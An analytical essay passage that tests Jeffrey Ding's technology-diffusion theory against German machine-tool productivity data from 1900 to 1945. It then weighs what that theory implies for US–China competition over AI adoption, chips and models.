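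A more important limit of the pre-war evidence is that patents record what toolmakers invented, not how many German workshops bought the tools. Reinecker's purchases don't show this either, since it bought single machines to copy them. Evidence from trade is more suggestive. After 1900 about a quarter of American machine-tool exports went to Germany, and as early as 1882 German firms were offering copies in London for 25 to 40 percent less than the originals. German manufacturers could therefore get American designs, often cheaply, but this doesn't show how many such machines they installed per worker.

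Knowledge also passed between German industries. Streb, Baten and Yin (2006), in *Technological and geographical knowledge spillover in the German empire 1877–1918*, studied 39,343 high-value patents and found that knowledge from related industries was a major source of innovation. Dyes led one wave of patents, from 1887 to 1896, and electrical engineering led another from 1903. Streb, Wallusch and Yin (2007), in *Knowledge Spill-over from New to Old Industries*, studied dye makers and the textile firms that bought from them. Such links support the leading-sector view, which depends on dyes having benefited the rest of the economy. But more inventions do not necessarily raise output per worker, and better dyes would have done little to improve spinning or weaving.

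Ding's comparison of machine tools in 1930 draws on *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013), which compares German government surveys with inventories from the magazine *American Machinist*. Both countries used much the same types of machine, but in different proportions. German metalworking had as many lathes per worker as American metalworking and almost as many turret lathes, which a skilled worker sets up and a less skilled one can then operate. It had only about half as many automatic lathes and production grinders, which were important for making engines in large numbers. By 1938 German firms had closed about half the gap in grinders and somewhat less of the gap in automatic lathes.

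American metalworkers produced about twice as much as German ones around 1930. Output per worker is machines per worker multiplied by output per machine, so the American advantage was roughly:

1.1 (machines per worker) × 1.8 (output per machine) = 2.0

The number of machines therefore accounts for little of the difference. The type of machine accounts for more, because an automatic lathe can make more parts than an ordinary one, but the calculation cannot separate the effect of machine type from how well each factory used its machines. Germany's experience in the Second World War also suggests that adding machines did not by itself raise productivity much. By January 1945 German metalworking had nearly 50 per cent more machine tools per worker than American metalworking, yet the gap in output per worker had not narrowed, partly because German industry was by then using starved forced labourers.

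The figures from Ristuccia and Tooze support Ding's claim that Germany lacked particular tools for mass production in 1930, but they do not show how large the shortage was before the First World War. The German surveys date from 1935 and 1938, so even the 1930 figures are minimum estimates. Part of the 1930 gap also could not have existed in 1913, because some of the machines were too new. German metalworking had centreless grinders at only 42 percent of the American rate in 1930, but the machine was a recent product of the American car industry that German firms copied in the 1920s.

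### Owning machines and using them well

In *The Yankees of Europe?* (2016), Timmer, Veenstra and Woltjer tried to separate the effect of having less equipment from the effect of using it less well. They used data envelopment analysis, which compares each industry with the best practice observed at a similar level of capital per worker.

Suppose an American industry has 10 units of capital per worker and produces 100 units of output per worker, which is the best anyone achieves with that much capital. The best that anyone achieves with 8 units of capital is 90. A German industry has 8 units of capital and produces 54. Its output relative to the American industry's then splits into two parts:

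54 ÷ 100 = (90 ÷ 100) × (54 ÷ 90) = 0.90 × 0.60

In this invented example, having less capital reduces the German industry's output by 10 percent of the American level. Using its capital less well than the best industry reduces its output by 40 percent of what it could otherwise produce. Timmer and colleagues similarly find that by 1936 most of the gap came from inefficient assimilation, meaning that German firms had adopted modern techniques but got less out of them. Differences in technique explained less of the gap.

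An earlier version of the study, *The Yanks of Europe?*, compares 1909 with 1936. Capital per worker in German manufacturing rose considerably between those years, which should have allowed Germany to catch up, but low efficiency prevented it. Veenstra (2014), in *Missed opportunities?*, likewise concludes that Germany acquired American-type technology rapidly between the wars but used it inefficiently.

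Efficiency in this sense is the part of the gap that differences in capital don't explain, so it can reflect inexperienced managers, short production runs, idle machines and errors in the data. The year 1936 was also unusual, because Germany was rearming while American industry was still recovering from the Depression.

Applying the result to 1913 has a more basic problem. If German firms acquired American-type equipment quickly between the wars, they must have had less of it before, so a shortage of machinery probably explains more of the gap in 1913 than in 1936. This supports the argument of Ding, who also cites Timmer and colleagues for his figures on machinery. But the later history is harder to reconcile with his argument, because German manufacturing productivity fell from about 56 to 50 percent of the American level between 1909 and the mid-1930s, just as German factories were becoming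 better equipped.

Whether poor assimilation counts against Ding depends on what he means by diffusion. If a technology has spread once firms have installed it, a German factory that used its new automatic lathes badly had still adopted them. Assimilation would then be a separate cause, and a theory about how widely technologies spread would not explain most of the gap in 1936. Ding could reply that diffusion also includes learning to use the machines well. American factories gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the work around them, and he would expect a country with more capable engineers to make such changes sooner. By this broader definition, Germany's diffusion was incomplete in 1936. Its rapid growth after 1945 could be the delayed result of the interwar investment, which Veenstra considers a necessary first step toward that growth.

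But the broader meaning of diffusion makes the theory harder to test. If a technology counts as widespread only when firms use it productively, the country with the widest diffusion will be the most productive almost by definition. Ding would need to measure the cause separately, for instance by checking whether German industries with more trained engineers came closer to best practice with the same equipment. If they did, the skill infrastructure he emphasizes would help explain assimilation as well as adoption. Otherwise, small orders and small plants would be more likely causes.

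## What the German case implies for US–China competition in AI

In the last chapter of his book, Ding concludes that the United States is in a stronger position than China in the competition over artificial intelligence. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like machine tools and electricity. The German record supports his forecast only if AI spreads through economies in much the same way as they did.

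### From machine tools to AI

Ding first has to show that AI is a general-purpose technology. In a 2024 podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he notes that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology ones. He also compares how much two technologies change each other, saying that advances in AI will transform electric cars but better electric cars will do little for AI.

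Ding argues that no country can keep the inventions in a field as broad as AI to itself. Several countries built power stations at nearly the same time in the 1880s, and he expects several to have leading AI firms. A lasting national advantage would then have to come from using AI more widely than other countries do.

He also expects the gains to take decades. He told ECIPE that he dates the technology from 2012, when a program called AlexNet used deep learning, the method behind today's AI, to beat older approaches in an image-recognition contest. The electric dynamo took about four decades to raise American productivity, and the same lag would put AI's main effect around 2052. Ding accepts that lags have shortened somewhat, and he forecasts only that AI will have no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it fastest.

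If this is right, training ordinary engineers matters more than being first. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, Ding described such an engineer as someone who can take a freely available model, train it further on an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work.

Like Imperial Germany, China has excellent research and some world-leading industries but, in Ding's view, is slower to spread new technology to ordinary firms. He told The Wire China, a business magazine, that China ranked around the world's top ten on indicators of innovation, such as the reputation of its best three universities. On indicators of diffusion, such as ties between universities and industry, its average rank was closer to the 40s. China's electric vehicles correspond to Germany's dyes in this comparison, though Ding himself more often likens them to Japan's consumer electronics.

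In 1913 Germany had the stronger science and the United States was better at adopting new technology, so the innovator and the adopter were easier to tell apart. Today American firms also make the most capable AI models. If the United States gains most from AI, a defender of the leading-sector view could therefore cite that result as support too.

### Who is using AI more?

Most of the figures behind Ding's judgement predate ChatGPT. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that American firms' average cloud-computing adoption rate was over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Cloud adoption matters because most companies access AI through computers they rent over the internet. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States also produced more than twice as many AI papers as China with authors from both a company and a university. Chinese businesses had been slow to install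 industrial robots and the software that runs factories.

Ding's best-known figure is that 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones could train AI engineers in 2020–21. A university qualified if at least one of its researchers had published at a leading AI conference. Ding chose this low threshold to show how many institutions lie below the elite. However, it measures research, which he thinks others overrate, and does not count students. China produces more science and engineering graduates than the United States, and many of its universities have added AI degrees since 2018. Ding cites a Chinese white paper that found many of them short of the computers and data students need for practical work.

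By 2024, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation and the United States had 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China had 5.1 times as many robots, but it has about four times as many people, so it had only about 1.3 times as many robots per person. A larger share of Chinese people work in factories, so China's lead per factory worker is smaller still and may not exist.

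Surveys of AI use disagree, largely because they count different things. CSIS compares three:

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations that say they are "using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

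The first survey gives China a clear lead, but it also found American organisations slightly ahead in "fully implementing" AI. In McKinsey's results, 25 percent of respondents in Greater China used AI for work and 31 percent for both work and private purposes, compared with 15 and 42 percent in North America. Each pair adds up to the total in the table, so the first figure in each seems to count people who used AI only for work. That would make overall use at work about equal, at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. Microsoft's figures show a larger share of people using AI in the United States, but they imply more users in China, with 150 million compared with 58 million.

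Ding told UBS that he would disregard such surveys because respondents exaggerate and interpret the questions differently. He prefers to look at which specialists firms are hiring and how many tokens (the units of text or data that a model reads and generates) they use. His caution fits the German evidence, since German factories between the wars acquired modern machines but did not match American results with them. His preferred measures also have gaps. He takes Chinese companies' reluctance to pay for AI subscriptions as a sign of weak demand, but a company that runs a free model on its own computers needs no subscription, and outsiders cannot easily count its tokens.

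Evidence about AI developers does not settle the matter either. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou 2026) describes a study of these developers published by the research organisation RAND in August 2026. American developers were more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers in robotics, vehicles, manufacturing and energy. The study shows what firms offered for sale, as the patents of German toolmakers did before 1914, but not how many customers used those products well.

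The available figures on AI adoption are too inconsistent to show clearly whether the United States or China leads. Many observers assumed by late 2026 that China was ahead, but in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, questions how large that lead is.

### Adoption as government policy

The Chinese government has made adoption an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy, and in December eight ministries followed with a plan for manufacturing. Hao Chen, a political economy researcher at Harvard, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that these documents set targets for individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles. In *China's AI Strategy*, Balavadze (2026) finds the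 same priority in the new Five-Year Plan, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology.

When his book came out, Ding told The Wire China that Chinese leaders had learned the wrong lessons from past industrial revolutions, because they were preoccupied with leading in innovation. AI Plus makes that criticism less convincing. Chen thinks China has what it needs to adopt AI quickly: local governments that act on central guidance, state investors, and large manufacturers willing to try robots in their factories.

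Ding still doubts whether a government can order this kind of adoption. It can build a high-speed railway at a loss, but a private firm will buy industrial software only if it expects to profit. Central planners may also back the wrong version of a technology. A training programme designed a few years before ChatGPT would probably have concentrated on image recognition and missed language models. Officials may also meet their targets by counting installations. Ding told ECIPE he thought the Chinese hospitals that announced they had adopted the model DeepSeek were just seeking publicity.

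The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding likens the plan's measures to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. He told UBS that he worries most about restrictions on foreign talent and cuts to higher education, because immigrant software engineers helped the United States stay ahead of Japan. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he urged the government to prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to artificial general intelligence. He still thinks the United States has more room for mistakes than China, which he says trails it in cloud computing and in keeping business records digitally.

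### The objections in the roundtable

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and this objection applies to AI too. If green technology turned out to matter more, he argues, a country might need different institutions to spread it. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts the technical fields covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. Such a count can show that a technology has many possible uses but not that it will make firms more productive. Ding himself recalls that people once expected nanotechnology to be transformative. Drezner's objection is weaker for AI, which already has uses in many industries, but it still applies to the size of the gains.

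Drezner also argues that a lag of several decades makes the theory nearly useless to politicians, who need results sooner. Ding points to the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law best known for subsidising chip factories. He adds that his theory can at least warn governments against harmful steps, such as turning away Chinese students. But he told The New Bazaar that the factories received funding much faster than the training programmes, because no organised interest group lobbies for slightly better training for everyone. This supports Drezner's view of the politics but does not show that the theory is wrong.

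Kang's point about population favours China, which has four times as many people as the United States and could match American GDP with a quarter of the output per head. Ding again answers that efficiency matters too. He puts China's GDP at around 65 percent of the American level, which works out at about 16 percent per head. Japan's GDP peaked at 71 percent of the American level, with far higher output per head than China's.

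As with Germany in 1913, which measure matters more depends on whether the question is about military spending or efficiency. Kang also thinks China may be more efficient than Ding's argument suggests, because Ding's own book attributes 78 percent of Chinese growth from 1978 to 2007 to total factor productivity. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* cites an estimate that productivity growth later slowed, from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after.

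Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. Ding does not address this question in his roundtable response, though it is perhaps the most serious one for his use of history.

### When the technology can do the engineering

In Ding's theory, a general-purpose technology spreads slowly partly because few people know how to apply it. Unlike a lathe, an AI system can write software and explain how to use it, so it can do some of the work of fitting a model to a company's needs. If AI systems became good enough at this, a small firm could adopt AI without hiring a specialist. The number of universities that train AI engineers would then matter less, and so would China's shortage of AI specialists, which its labour ministry has put at 5 million.

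This would not necessarily help China catch up. A country that relied on AI for engineering would need good models and enough chips to run them, so the advantage might pass from the country with more engineers to the one with more computing power. The United States could lead in either case, but only a lead based on engineers would confirm Ding's explanation.

Ding accepts that the necessary skills may change, and suggested to The New Bazaar that adopting AI might become more a matter of communicating well with it. But he expects that people will still have to supervise the systems and companies will still have to reorganise, as factories did before they gained much from electric motors. His argument is more convincing for hospitals and factories, with their equipment and safety rules, than for software firms, which have less to rebuild.

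### Whether an early lead would last

AI can also speed up AI research. Ding told The New Bazaar that this is the main objection he hears from people in national security. They argue that AI systems will build better ones, and the leading country will suddenly have the equivalent of "a hundred million programmers". It could then pull so far ahead that wider adoption elsewhere would not make up the difference.

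A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that a country's gain from AI is the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by how useful the AI is. Country A has the newest models and uses them in 40 percent of its economy. Country B uses AI in 50 percent, but its models are six months older. If AI becomes 10 percent more useful each year, B's models are about 95 percent as useful as A's:

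country A: 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40

country B: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.48

The wider adopter gains more, as Ding would expect. If AI instead becomes four times as useful each year, models that are six months older are only half as useful:

country A: 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40

country B: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Now the leader gains more. If it also used its models to lengthen its lead beyond six months, the difference would grow. The numbers are invented, but they show that Ding's conclusion depends on how fast AI becomes more useful to the firms that adopt it. If firms need years to reorganise, that usefulness can grow much more slowly than the models improve. Ding does not claim to have settled this. He says he reasons from past technologies while his critics reason from what they see in the leading laboratories, and that the debate needs both kinds of reasoning.

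Anthropic, one of those laboratories, makes the opposing case in *2028* (2026), arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI will soon be powerful enough to enable repression on a new scale and even alter the balance of power. Ding criticised the company's position in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the importance of frontier models, but its argument is also partly about military advantage, which Ding's theory does not measure. A state might gain such an advantage from better AI long before its economy became more productive, and the German productivity record cannot rule that out.

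### Restrictions on chips and models

Before 1914 a textile firm did not need a German laboratory to use German dyes, and a German toolmaker could buy an American machine and copy it. AI, by contrast, depends on advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Running a model requires these chips, as does developing one, so export controls can slow a rival's adoption as well as its research. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic considers access to these chips the critical bottleneck. Ding agrees that restricted access is one reason Chinese laboratories invest less than American ones, but he gives more weight to weak demand from Chinese companies.

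The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. Chen says Chinese suppliers had less than 10 percent of China's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 percent three years later. A larger share does not prove that Chinese firms have enough chips, because it can rise simply when foreign sellers have to leave the market. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report on a large AI conference in China, concludes that the shortage is real but that Chinese firms are adapting to it.

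Models have so far been easier to obtain. Many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, and CSIS notes that the American company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. This fits Ding's argument well, since Airbnb can benefit from a Chinese model without inventing it. But Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If the leading developers in both countries kept their best models from foreign users, each country could spread only the models it had built or could still obtain, and invention would matter more than it does in Ding's theory.

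### Evidence that would favour each side

A large rise in productivity before 2030 would show that Ding was wrong about the timing, but he could still be right that the widest adopter gains most. Testing that claim would require two countries with models of similar quality but different levels of adoption. Ding's theory would gain support if productivity grew faster in the country with more AI engineers in ordinary firms. Faster growth in a country with better models, even when its rival used AI just as widely, would support the leading-sector view.

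American success would be weak evidence for either theory over the other as long as the United States has both the best models and, as Ding believes, the better conditions for adoption. Stronger evidence would come from China gaining more from AI despite having weaker models. That would refute Ding's forecast about the United States but support his claim that adoption matters more than invention.

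Researchers could test the role of training sooner by comparing firms in the same industry that use the same AI model. If firms with AI engineers benefit much more from it, the gains still depend on skilled people, as they did with machine tools. If firms without AI engineers do just as well, the model is replacing the engineers' skills, and the number of engineers a country trains will be a poor guide to how much it gains from AI.
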